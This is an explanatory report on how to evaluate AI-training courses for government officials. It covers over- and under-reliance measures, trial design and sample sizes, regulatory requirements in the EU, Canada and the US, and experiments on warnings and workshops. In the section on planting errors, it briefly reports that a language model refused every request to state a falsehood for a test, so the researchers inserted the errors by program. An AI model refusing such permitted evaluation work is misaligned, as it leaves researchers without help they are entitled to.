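Misinformation researchers have argued for years over whether *Bad News*, a popular training programme, works like Course A or Course B. It is a free online game in which players practise the tricks people use to spread false stories. Early evaluations asked people to rate the reliability of headlines before and after playing. Ratings of fake headlines fell, which the researchers took as a sign that the game worked, but they would also have fallen if players had simply come to distrust everything.

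Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, describe a reanalysis by two of them that tested whether players got better at telling true headlines from false ones or just became more suspicious of both. In all but two of the experiments it covered, players only became more suspicious. One exception was a study of 1,002 people in India, which found that players became clearly better at telling the headlines apart. Everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another set after it, so the second set may just have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the study with 150 Indian participants, half of whom saw the sets in the opposite order, and found no significant change in suspicion or in the ability to tell true headlines from false ones.

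The dispute continues. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, covering videos as well as games. It found that such training improved discrimination and, in a, passage Stafford quotes in *Helping people spot misinformation*, did so "without inducing response bias". Both sides have some stake in the answer. Sander van der Linden, an author of the favourable analysis, also ran the game's first evaluation, and the critics are defending their own earlier work. The larger body of data favours the training, though an average over many games and videos can't show whether any particular one works. Nobody in this dispute now defends the original measure, a drop in the ratings of false items. Courses for officials that report only how many errors participants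 caught have the same flaw.

### Whether the advice changed anyone's mind

H and F describe final decisions, so they don't show whether an official who rejected a wrong recommendation noticed the error or had decided before looking at the recommendation, as the child-welfare teams in Douglas County did. To find out, researchers often use a two-step test in which people record their own answer, see the recommendation and then answer again. Raees and Papangelis found this procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed.

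It allows two further measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the tool's answer when their first answer was wrong and the tool was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their first answer when it was right and the tool was wrong. About half of the reviewed studies used at least one of these measures. Some studies also reported how often people agreed with the AI or changed their answer after seeing its advice, but those figures don't account for whether the advice was right.

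*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of typical values. It pools 41,809 choices from ten datasets, made by people ranging from dermatologists to online volunteers. When the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong, people switched 34 percent of the time. When the AI was wrong and the person was right, they kept their answer 80 percent of the time. People mostly kept their own answer either way, so the 80 percent figure is weak evidence of vigilance. Treated as H = 0.80 and F = 0.66, these averages give a d′ of only about 0.43 and a c of about −0.63, so people rejected advice readily and with little skill when they disagreed with the AI. The AI was right 77 percent of the time overall, so Course A would be a poor choice for these people.

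The two-step test may change how officials treat the recommendation, because it asks them to commit to an answer before seeing it. If staff normally see the recommendation as soon as they open the file, the main test should also show it then. A smaller two-step test can then help explain the result.

### Designing the trial

Comparing officials before and after a course is not enough to show that the course changed their decisions, because people also improve with practice. In Benk and Miller's experiment, every group, including the one without AI, judged whether a theme was present more accurately in the second ten puzzles than in the first ten. An evaluator who tested only trained officials would credit the course with such improvement. Comparing officials who volunteered for the course with those who did not is also unreliable, because the volunteers may already be more careful.

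To measure whether a course changed decisions, evaluators can assign officials to it at random and test both the trained and untrained groups at the same times. The untrained group can take the course after the trial. In the meantime, they might attend an ordinary session on operating the software. The trial would then show whether the course had more effect than familiarity with the tool.

Officials are the right unit to randomise, rather than cases, because once an official has taken the course, it can affect every later decision they make. If officials are likely to pass on what they learned to colleagues, randomising whole offices is safer.

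The untrained officials also need to use the same tool for the same length of time, because using a tool changes how people make decisions. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance had dealt with this. They split the effect of having a tool into parts. In a made-up example, officials without the tool are right in 70 percent of cases throughout, while officials with it are right in 80 percent when they first use it and 76 percent after six months.

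- The immediate effect, on first use, is +10 points.
- The habituation effect, from repeated use, is −4 points.
- The global effect, which is the sum of the two, is +6 points after six months.
- The skilling effect appears when the agency takes the tool away. If officials who had used it for six months were then right in only 67 percent of cases, it would be −3 points, a loss of skill.

A course can help even if accuracy falls after it. Suppose the agency trains everybody in the week the tool arrives, tests them again six months later, and finds that accuracy has fallen from 80 to 76 percent. If untrained officials would have fallen to 72 percent over the same period, the course halved the decline. The agency can find this out only by also testing an untrained group that uses the same tool. Comparing the two groups also keeps the trial valid if the supplier updates the software halfway through,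 provided both groups get the update on the same day.

If a tool does harm at first and good later, Wang and Baiocchi suggest realistic practice before officials use it on actual cases. If the benefit fades, they suggest regular extra training sessions, preferably after interviews to find out whether people have started to follow the tool blindly or ignore it.

They also warn against the common shortcut of showing each person the recommendation for some cases and hiding it for the rest. What people learn from the cases with the tool carries over to those without it, and they learn less than they would from constant use. In one of their models, where people gradually learn which recommendations to accept, a long trial that showed the tool on a random half of cases would miss half of that improvement. Their own design gives some people the tool throughout, never gives it to others, and starts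 or stops access for the rest at staggered dates. An agency can stagger the starts by training a few offices each month, though it can't withdraw a course once people have taken it.

### Planting the errors

The test should use files with known answers, most with correct recommendations and some with planted errors. Closed cases are best, because a planted error in a live case could cost a claimant money. The errors should resemble the ones the tool actually makes. Peh and colleagues also advise including true but surprising statements, because officials could do well on a test that scores only the errors caught by being suspicious of everything.

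For a tool that writes drafts, H is the share of planted errors that the official corrects, and F is the share of correct statements that the official wrongly changes. When Peh and colleagues told a current language model to state a falsehood, it refused all five times, so they now use a program to insert the errors after the model has replied. The model also corrected every error in a draft when it had the source document to compare, so an official could pass the test without using any judgement by pasting both into a second AI. If the office allows that kind of checking at work, the test should allow it too, but the score then measures the official and the second AI together. Peh and colleagues work for an institute that is developing a commercial test of this kind, and they have so far tried their scoring only on simulated candidates.

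The number of planted errors is a compromise between a short test and a realistic one. If the tool errs 5 percent of the time, a test with the same error rate would need 120 cases to include six errors, which is too long. But officials who meet an error in every other case may become warier than they are at work. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* points to some evidence that the proportion of false items changes the results of misinformation training. Six errors in 30 cases seems reasonable. The evaluator can then put H and F from the test into the accuracy formula with the tool's real error rate, though officials probably catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

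Each official should take the test before the course, soon after it, and again after some months of ordinary work, with different files each time. The order of the files should vary at random between officials, to avoid the problem that undermined the Indian study. The delayed test matters most, because a course is hardly worth running if its effect lasts only a week.

Even then, officials know they are being tested. The trial should therefore also compare real decisions by trained and untrained officials, assessed by reviewers who don't know who took the course. Real cases can't replace planted errors, though, because wrong recommendations are too rare. If the tool errs 5 percent of the time, reviewers would have to read about 6,800 files per group to find 340 wrong recommendations.

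### How many officials

The figure of 340 comes from a sample-size calculation. Suppose officials now follow 60 percent of wrong recommendations, as in the worked example, and the commissioner wants to be able to detect a fall to 45 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it (80 percent "power") at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) / (0.60 − 0.45)² ≈ 170 decisions

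This formula assumes that the decisions are independent, as they would be if 170 officials each judged one planted error. Decisions by the same official tend to be correlated, because someone who is careless on one is more likely to be careless on the others. If each official judges m planted errors and answers by the same person correlate at r, the evaluator has to multiply the number of decisions by 1 + (m − 1)·r. With m = 6 and r = 0.2, the multiplier is 2, so each group needs 340 decisions, or about 57 officials.

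| Planted errors per official | Officials needed per group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 170 |
| 3 | 80 |
| 6 | 57 |
| 12 | 46 |
| 24 | 40 |

Lengthening the test soon stops reducing the number of officials needed. With this correlation, each group would need at least 34, however many planted errors the test included. Randomising whole offices increases the number needed. If ten officials from each office took part and colleagues' scores correlated at 0.05, it would rise from 57 to about 83.

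A trial of this size can detect a fall in over-reliance, but it could easily miss a rise in under-reliance that cancels the benefit. Suppose the course cuts over-reliance from 60 to 45 percent but raises the share of right recommendations that officials reject from 10 to 15 percent. If the tool is wrong 20 percent of the time, accuracy gains three points from the extra errors caught and loses four from the extra right recommendations rejected. To detect the five-point rise in under-reliance with the same power, each group would need about 160 officials judging 24 right recommendations each, assuming the same correlation of 0.2. If officials' scores before and after the course correlated at 0.6, adjusting for the pre-course score would cut that number to just over 100.

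Many agencies have fewer than 200 officials who use the same tool, so several would have to pool their staff. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, acknowledge that such tests take money and expertise, and that results from one setting may not carry over to another. They describe a cheaper alternative, a checklist on which an auditor confirms that the person overseeing the AI "has received adequate training". They suggest combining the two, with a proper test where the checklist leaves doubt. For a course that thousands of officials will take, one good trial probably costs much less than the staff time that a useless course would waste.

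Commissioners can't yet find the answer in published research, either. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 studies tested lay people or online workers, often on tasks unrelated to their expertise, and most measured a single session. These studies provide little evidence about how a benefits officer makes decisions in the sixth month of using a tool.

A trial can also include a third group that gets a new procedure instead of a course. Berger and colleagues calculated how one such procedure would have performed on their ten datasets. One person judges each case without seeing the AI's answer, and if the two disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen it, decides. This would have been right about 4.5 percentage points more often than giving people the AI's advice. The second person would have been needed in 22 to 49 percent of cases, and an agency would have to weigh that extra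 staff time against the cost of training.

### What confidence ratings, quizzes and usage logs can show

Confidence ratings measure how officials feel, which matters if they are too nervous to override any recommendation, but they don't measure whether the feeling is justified. Raees and Papangelis note that people can express high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them.

Confidence ratings are more useful when officials give one for each test case instead of one for the whole course. An official who is 90 percent sure of each of 30 answers but gets only 21 right (70 percent) is overconfident, and an evaluator can check whether training narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. A course that raised confidence from 60 to 90 percent while d′ stayed at 1.03 would be worrying, because officials who feel sure have less reason to open the file.

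Quizzes show whether officials have learned the facts in the course. Peh and colleagues cite a review that found 16 scales of AI literacy, only three of which tested performance. The rest asked people to rate themselves. They point out that even a real knowledge test doesn't show whether someone would catch an error under time pressure. A quiz can still help explain a poor result. In Douglas County, a few questions about the tool's inputs would have revealed the caseworkers' mistake about criminal records. Questions about the tool officials use are likely to be more useful for this than questions about AI in general.

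Usage logs show whether officials use the tool, how often they override it and how long they take, but there is no correct level for any of these measures. Overrides doubled after Course A and rose by six after Course B, so a commissioner who judged the courses by the log would buy the wrong one.

Time spent is no better as a measure. Benk and Miller's participants took 28.9 seconds per puzzle when the system gave only a recommendation and 48.5 seconds when it offered evidence to explore and no recommendation, but the slower group was not significantly more accurate. Very short times are more informative. If the log shows that an official accepted forty flags in ten minutes without opening a file, she did not check those cases. If she had opened all forty files, the evaluator would still need the planted errors to find out whether she knew what to look for.

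## What governments require and what their courses record

A rule on AI training can require officials to attend a course, to know certain things afterwards, or to decide cases competently. Most current rules state the attendance requirement clearly but are vague about how well officials must decide cases. A commissioner should know which kind of rule applies, because an agency can comply with many of them without finding out whether its officials have become better at judging AI recommendations.

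### The European Union's duties

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act concerns AI literacy in any organisation that supplies or uses AI. Articles 14 and 26 concern human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include tools public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits.

Until July 2026, Article 4 of the EU AI Act required organisations to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this to a duty to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". It adds that organisations don't have to guarantee a specific level of literacy in any individual. According to the preamble, a strict duty does not suit every organisation and places an extra burden on smaller firms in particular. The weaker duty also applies to large public authorities.

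The measures must still take account of what staff already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect. That favours a course on benefit claims for benefits staff over one general module for everybody. But an authority could probably comply by offering a suitable course, even if nobody learned much from it. The Commission must publish practical examples of compliance, and these may be more demanding than the article.

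The Omnibus did not change Articles 14 and 26, which require more. Under Article 14, suppliers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and disregard or reverse that output. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

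Because Article 26 lists competence separately from training, a certificate of attendance should not be enough to satisfy it. But neither article explains how an authority should show that an overseer is competent, so an inspector might accept the certificate anyway. The tests of human oversight that Langer, Lazar and Baum discuss would give the inspector better evidence of competence.

Authorities also have a long time to prepare. Under the Omnibus, these two articles apply from 2 December 2027 to benefits tools and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III. A public authority that already has such a tool by then, and doesn't significantly change its design, has until 2 August 2030. Article 4, the least demanding of the three articles, is therefore the only one that binds a benefits office in December 2026.

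### Canada and the United States

Canada's federal rule is more specific about what training should achieve. Before a revision in June 2025, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required training in the "design, function, and implementation" of the system so that employees could "review, explain and oversee its operations". The rule therefore concerned the particular system an employee used rather than AI in general.

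*How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, a draft guide from the Government of Canada, describes training requirements that increased with the system's impact level, from I for decisions with little effect to IV for those with very serious and lasting effects. Level I systems required no training. At Level II the agency had to provide documentation on the system's design and functions, and at Level III employees also had to complete training courses. For Level IV, an appendix to the directive required recurring courses and a way to verify that employees had completed them.

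Even for the most serious decisions, Canada asked agencies to verify only that employees had completed the training. An employee who clicked through every slide would have passed that check, whether or not she could review or oversee anything. Agencies bound by the directive need to read the revised appendix, but the old one is still a useful warning. It described an ability but required only proof of attendance, probably because attendance is much easier to prove.

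In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires US agencies to give operators of "high-impact" AI enough training, assessment and oversight to interpret its output and act on it. AI is high-impact when its output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The memorandum requires operators to be able to make competent decisions, but it doesn't prescribe a test of that ability, so one agency could test operators with planted errors and another could give them a ten-question quiz.

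The federal rule could affect many offices. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* counts 41 agencies that reported AI uses for the 2025 federal inventory, up from 21 in 2023. Many of those uses will not be high-impact, but a central test shared by several agencies would cost less than 41 separate ones.

### Courses for the whole workforce

In February 2026, Washington, DC, required every employee and contractor to take a free, self-paced course on generative AI. They have 90 days from notification to complete it, according to the DC Office of the Chief Technology Officer's *DC Becomes First Major U.S. City to Require Responsible AI Training* (2026). The course covers the tools' abilities and limits, and teaches that staff remain responsible for decisions they make with AI support. The announcement doesn't mention any test of those decisions.

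InnovateUS, a non-profit training programme based at Northeastern University, provides the course. The city's announcement directs staff to "Using GenAI in Government". InnovateUS's *At-your-own pace online courses* gives that title to the first of two parts. The second, which the announcement doesn't mention, is called "Understanding Risks and Building Resilience". A commissioner elsewhere who wants to copy the mandate should find out whether it includes both parts, because, judging by its title, the second may contain much of the material on errors.

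A course for all staff has to suit people in different jobs. A city lawyer, a parks manager and a benefits caseworker may all draft emails with a chatbot, so they can learn something from the same lesson. But perhaps only the caseworker has to decide whether a claimant's risk score is wrong, and a general course on generative AI is unlikely to help her much with that.

In June 2026, Jamaica announced mandatory AI training for government officers "from top all the way down". Trevor Forrest, a senior government adviser, said they would learn what AI is, its ethics and how it could make their work easier, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Government workers to receive mandatory training in AI* (2026). Forrest said some officials dislike the technology because they fear for their jobs, and he hoped training would lead more of them to adopt it. By that standard, the programme will succeed if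 more officials use AI willingly, whether or not their decisions change.

The table compares the rules by what they demand.

| Rule | Attendance | Knowledge | Competent decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 4 | Not expressly | Support for learning, with no guaranteed level | No |
| EU, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027 at the earliest) | Training for overseers | Yes, of the system's limits and output | Yes, but no set test |
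| Canada, wording before June 2025 | Yes, at Levels III and IV | Yes, of the particular system | Stated as the aim, but not tested |
| US, M-25-21 | Training for operators | Yes, enough to interpret the output | Yes, but the agency chooses the assessment |
| Washington, DC | Yes, within 90 days | Intended | No test announced |
| Jamaica | Yes | Intended | No test announced |

### The InnovateUS surveys

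InnovateUS also has one of the largest sets of data on officials' AI training, and it published a report on its first results in October 2026. Lee Rainie and Gregory Porumbescu introduced the report in Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability*, whose subtitle refers to "Training 250,000 Public Servants on AI". According to the text, the figure of more than 250,000 covers courses and workshops in AI, human-centred design and data analysis, so the number who studied AI may be smaller.

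*51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports* (Blake, 2026) describes an InnovateUS report based on 106,300 survey responses from before courses and 67,002 from afterwards, collected between June 2024 and May 2026. Before their first course, 51 percent of respondents had never used generative AI, and another 14 percent had tried it only outside work. Among those who didn't use it, 28 percent said it did not apply to their role, 23 percent didn't know how to use it, and 19 percent were unsure whether they were allowed to.

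These answers are useful to a course designer. Someone who has never used a chatbot needs to learn how it works before she can practise judging its drafts, and someone who doesn't know whether she may use it needs a clear rule from her employer. More confidence is a reasonable early aim for these beginners.

After a course, participants, especially beginners, reported clear gains in their ability to imagine practical uses for AI. InnovateUS measured only reported confidence and intended use, a limitation it acknowledges in its report. Confidence doesn't show whether officials make better decisions. The sample was also voluntary, so it doesn't represent the whole government workforce. People who choose an AI course and fill in its survey are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues.

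There were also only 63 post-course responses for every 100 pre-course ones, and a gap like this can make confidence appear to rise. Suppose 100 people rate their confidence from 1 to 5 before a course. The 63 who will finish it average 3.2, and the 37 who will drop out average 2.4, so the whole group averages 2.9. If the course has no effect, the 63 still average 3.2 in the second survey, and confidence seems to have risen by 0.3. An evaluator can avoid this mistake by comparing only people who answered both surveys. Even then, people may give higher ratings after a course because they think they ought to have learned something.

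Rainie and Porumbescu write that training alone "doesn't tell us whether learning turns into judgment", and they describe training's effect on everyday work as the project's next challenge.

InnovateUS could start by using its existing surveys to show each participant one short AI draft and its source document, and ask whether the draft is correct. Half the participants, chosen at random, would get a draft with a planted error, and the rest would get a correct one. InnovateUS would also randomly assign participants to see the draft before or after the course. Because each participant would see only one draft, practice on the test could not explain an improvement.

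If 67,002 people finished, each of the four groups would have about 16,750 members, enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of about 1.5 percentage points in the share of errors caught or of sound drafts rejected. The analysis would have to exclude everyone who dropped out, including those who had already seen a draft. The participants would still be volunteers tested on the day they finished a course, but the test would measure their judgement and take each of them a few minutes.

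### Pilots that measure confidence and minutes

New York State used InnovateUS training in a pilot across several agencies, including the departments of Labor and Health. Participants also got access to AI Pro, a secure assistant based on Google's Gemini. Government Technology reports that 41 percent of participants had never used generative AI and 87 percent had no previous training in it. By the end, their confidence in using AI had "increased by 36 percent".

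That figure is hard to interpret. If half the participants felt confident at the start, a 36 percent rise could mean that the share reached 68 percent or, if the rise was in percentage points, 86 percent. The figure could also refer to an average rating. A commissioner should ask for the two original numbers and the wording of the question, since a percentage change alone can't be compared with results from another course.

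According to Reboot Democracy, Pennsylvania trained 175 employees to use ChatGPT responsibly and recorded how much time they reported saving with it. The average was 95 minutes on days they used it for drafting, research and summarising dense documents, which would be about a fifth of a seven-and-a-half-hour working day. If that estimate is even roughly right, the tool was worth having for these employees.

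But the figure shows little about the training. The employees received the training and the tool together, so nobody can say how much time they would have saved with ChatGPT alone. They also estimated the savings themselves. The estimate covers only the days when they used ChatGPT, so it can't simply be multiplied by the number of working days in a year.

Judging a course by the time officials save can favor over-reliance on the tool. Suppose an official needs 40 minutes to write a letter unaided. With ChatGPT she can draft it in 10 minutes and check it against the file in another 15, which saves 15 minutes. A colleague who skips the check saves 30. By this measure the colleague did twice as well, and a course that persuaded him to check his drafts would look like a failure.

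National trials have relied on similar measures. In late 2024 the British government gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 civil servants, who estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. Australia's trial of the same assistant that year found that staff who had received several forms of training were more likely to feel confident using it than those who had received only one. But staff who were already keen may have attended more training, so the difference doesn't show that training caused the confidence.

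| Programme | Outcome recorded | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| InnovateUS | Reported confidence and intended use | Whether participants judge AI output better |
| New York | Reported confidence | The same |
| Pennsylvania | Employees' estimates of time saved | Whether the work was right, and what the training added |
| Britain, Copilot trial | Users' estimates of time saved | The same |
| Australia, Copilot trial | Reported confidence, by amount of training | Whether training caused it, and whether decisions improved |

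All of these figures are still of some use to an agency that wants to know whether its staff like a tool or whether to buy more licences.

### Face searches by untrained staff

Unlike confidence ratings, attendance records can show when training never took place. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal government's auditor, used them this way in a 2023 report on face recognition. It examined seven law-enforcement agencies that used commercial or non-profit services to search for a person by photograph.

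All seven agencies began using these services without requiring staff to take any training in face recognition. The six with usable records ran about 60,000 searches while they had no training requirement. The FBI had said internally that certain staff must take training before using one of the services, but in practice it only recommended the training. Of the 196 staff who had used the service, 10 had completed the course.

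The GAO compared the list of people who had used the service with the list of people who had finished the course, and found that not all 196 were trained, although an outsider might have assumed so from the FBI's assurance. Any agency can make this comparison, and should do so before any more ambitious evaluation, because a course can't improve the decisions of staff who never took it.

The comparison can't show how many of the 60,000 searches led to a wrong match, or whether the ten trained employees made fewer mistakes than the other 186. Training all 196 might not have changed much, since experiments on face matching cast doubt on whether short courses improve people's accuracy.

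### A court report in Victoria

In the Australian state of Victoria, a child-protection worker used ChatGPT to help write a report for the Children's Court. Reboot Democracy cites the case as an example of the risks of not training staff. The worker had received no AI training, entered confidential details about the family and did not notice that the chatbot's text understated signs of danger.

The state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner, published its investigation in September 2024. The child-protection service had been told that the father used the child's doll for sexual purposes, but the report to the court cited the doll as a sign that the parents provided age-appropriate toys. According to the investigation, the court report did not change the outcome of the case. The regulator still ordered the department to bar child-protection staff from using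 ChatGPT and similar tools.

The department offered staff general online modules on privacy, security and human rights, and had a policy on the acceptable use of technology. The regulator decided that these were not enough to deal with the risks of generative AI.

An introductory AI course would probably have prevented only part of the incident. A clear rule against entering personal information into a public chatbot takes a minute to teach and might have stopped the worker from disclosing the family's details. The worker more likely missed the error about the doll because they didn't compare the draft with the case notes closely enough than because they lacked professional knowledge. A child-protection worker who knew the file would presumably have understood what the doll meant. A general warning that chatbots make mistakes might have encouraged a closer look, but the worker would still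 have had to spot the error.

One case can't show how often this happens, or whether trained workers would do better, but it gives a course designer good material for a test. The designer could take a closed, anonymised file, produce a draft report that presents one serious fact as a strength of the family, and see who corrects it. Other drafts should describe real strengths.

### How to read a syllabus and its evaluation

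A commissioner can usually judge a course from its syllabus, its final test and a few pages of results. These questions are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to answer.

1. **Which tool and which decisions does the course cover?** "Generative AI in government" may suit people who draft letters. Staff who receive risk scores need cases with risk scores.

2. **What do participants spend their time doing?** Add up the minutes in which they judge an output against a file. In many syllabuses this will be a small part of the total, after videos, prompt writing and policy. A phrase such as "hands-on activities" could describe either writing prompts or finding errors.

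3. **Do the exercises include both wrong and right recommendations?** If every example is a famous failure, participants can succeed by rejecting everything.

4. **What must someone do to pass?** Look for more than completion or a quiz. The Federation of American Scientists, for example, has proposed a training pilot in which an independent assessor would score each learner's work during a live demonstration and a short oral defence. Learners would have to show all six required competencies. An official could be asked in the same way to decide several cases and explain why she followed or rejected each recommendation.

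5. **Who took the course, and who should have?** Compare the list of people who finished with the list of people who use the tool, as the GAO did. Ask how many participants answered the first survey but not the last.

6. **What did the evaluation count?** Look for the shares of wrong and of right recommendations that officials rejected, as well as any figures on satisfaction, confidence or minutes saved.

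7. **Was there an untrained group with the same tool?** Without one, practice alone may explain an improvement.

8. **When did the last measurement take place?** Look for a result from several months after the course.

Few providers will have good answers to all eight questions, and a new course can't yet have six-month results. The third and fourth are worth insisting on before signing a contract, because the provider can change the exercises and the final test at modest cost. An agency can organise the untrained group and the later measurement itself if it decides to before the first officials take the course.

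## Teaching officials about AI and its errors

Much of the usual course for officials is about AI itself. Officials learn how a model produces its output, where it tends to fail and what automation bias is, and they are told to check the tool's output. When the tool is a chatbot, they typically learn that it predicts likely text instead of looking up facts, see examples of answers it made up and get tips on writing prompts. When it is a risk score like Smart Check's, they might learn which data the model uses, which past cases it was trained on and how often its flags are false.

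Ibrahim and colleagues make the usual case for such lessons, that people who understand how AI works and its limits can make better-informed decisions about when to rely on it. They also suggest giving users simple summaries of how well a system is likely to perform, since the scores researchers publish mean little to most people.

The hope is that officials who learn about the AI's errors will check its recommendations and reject the wrong ones. For example, an Amsterdam enforcement employee learns that many flags are false, so she becomes suspicious of the flag on the woman with a second adult at her address. She opens the file, finds the letter about the man who moved out, and drops the case.

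The official can go wrong at every step. She may know how many flags are false and still not suspect this one. She may suspect it and dismiss it without opening the file, which is a mistake if the flag is correct. She may open the file but read only the bank statements, or read the letter without realising that it settles the matter.

### Suspicion without more checking

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a lesson of this kind on 36 final-year pupils in Estonia. About half, chosen at random, read a text on how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. The others read only a general introduction, which took about three and a half minutes less. All the pupils then attempted eight maths puzzles, each with a ChatGPT recommendation they could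 follow or reject. Four of the recommendations were wrong.

| | Introduction only | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations followed | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right recommendations rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |

Only the rise in the second row was statistically significant. The paper's title is stronger than its evidence, because with so few pupils the true change in over-reliance could be anything from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13. The estimate for under-reliance is just as rough, and the true rise could be anywhere from about 2 to 33 points.

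If the averages are right, though, this lesson worked like Course A, the invented course that made officials more suspicious of every recommendation. Pupils who read the lesson would make fewer mistakes in following or rejecting ChatGPT's recommendations only if more than about 70 percent of the recommendations were wrong. If 10 percent were wrong, these pupils would make about 15 more mistakes per 100 recommendations.

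The lesson doesn't seem to have led to more checking either. Pupils who read it took 1.56 minutes on average to decide whether to follow a recommendation, and the others took 1.64. But those who read the lesson were more likely to say that the text had taught them how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, so the lesson would have looked successful on a feedback form.

Earlier experiments had better results. Puppart and Aru cite a five-minute text by Morrill and Noetel (2023) that reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, and a study by Bo and colleagues (2024) in which explicit reminders to verify the output did the same. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin, in which people became less likely to follow wrong advice after reading a short warning that a model performs worse on data unlike the data it learned from. Chiang and Yin later studied machine-learning lessons for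 lay people in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (2022).

Puppart and Aru suggest that the Estonian lesson did worse because earlier studies used simulated AI systems, which people may not trust in the same way as ChatGPT. The content of the warning may also matter. Learning that a model does badly on unfamiliar data gives people a reason to doubt some of its recommendations, while learning that ChatGPT makes things up gives them a reason to doubt everything it says. That would explain why Chiang and Yin's text worked, but not why general reminders to verify did. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of warning directly.

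### Checking without better decisions

A warning can also lead people to check more without improving their decisions. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to play personnel officers. For each of two jobs, they chose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated everyone's suitability. The researchers planted three errors per job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister".

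All participants read basic instructions. One group also read a short warning that similar systems make errors and that participants should check all relevant information before deciding. Another group read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards.

The warning about errors led to more checking. For the first job, the group that read the warning opened about 15 pages of detail on the applicants, compared with 8 in the group that read only the basic instructions. Yet the two groups chose almost the same number of suitable applicants, 4.4 and 4.1 out of five for the first job and 4.4 and 4.5 for the second. This may be partly because the task was too easy to leave much room for improvement.

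Another reason may be that people looked in the wrong place. For the second job, the statistically significant increase in checking was in the transcripts of applicants' chatbot conversations, but the planted errors were visible only in the pages about applicants' professional background. The warning told people to check everything, and an official given the same instruction about a forty-page file will have to guess where to start.

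Telling participants that they were responsible had no significant effect on how much they checked or how well they chose. Courses for officials often include this message, as Washington's does. It may be worth teaching for legal reasons, but this experiment gives no reason to expect better decisions from it. Kupfer and colleagues note that responsibility is hard to vary in a laboratory, where everyone expects to be evaluated anyway. They also cite an older flight-simulator study in which people who learned about automation bias and were told that they should verify the system did better than people who only got prompts to verify it. Explaining the bias as well as warning about errors may therefore have some value.

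Motivation to answer correctly is not enough either. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately used a model that was usually wrong on the questions. People answered 27 percent of the questions correctly without AI and 9 percent with it. When the researchers offered money for correct answers, accuracy with AI rose to 16 percent, still well below the 27 percent without AI.

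Someone who rightly rejects a recommendation still has to find a better answer. In the Estonian experiment, pupils rejected wrong recommendations 69 times and then chose from the four remaining answers. They chose correctly 22 times, or 32 percent, compared with about 25 percent expected from guessing. These pupils needed help with maths more than another lesson about ChatGPT. Experienced caseworkers should be better at finding the right answer because they know the work, but a new recruit may have much the same difficulty as the pupils.

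### A workshop that included practice

A longer lesson with exercises had more encouraging results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 French pupils aged about 13 to 15, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. The workshop explained how language models generate text and why fluent answers can be wrong. Pupils then worked in small groups on tasks from other subjects. They predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary.

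Two days later, all 116 pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but the pupils did not know that half of these prompts left out important information.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Poor prompts accepted | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Good prompts accepted | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Follow-up question asked after accepting a poor prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
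| Average score out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The workshop group was also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Workshop pupils accepted fewer good prompts, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, so the workshop shows less sign of causing the general suspicion that the Estonian text seems to have produced. But workshop pupils were not significantly better at telling good prompts from poor ones either (d′ of 0.53 against 0.28). Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on doubts they already had. When pupils replaced a good prompt with their own, those without the workshop tended to get worse answers, while workshop pupils could do so without losing marks.

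Classes took the workshop according to the school's timetable, so one group may have been better at science to begin with. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and those who took it may have been keener. The study also can't show whether the explanation or the practice made the difference. Still, the result on follow-up questions is useful for trainers, because people can ask one when they doubt an answer, and rejecting the answer outright is often the wrong response. An official who doubts a draft could likewise ask the chatbot which document a statement came from, then open that document.

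### Physicians after 20 hours of training

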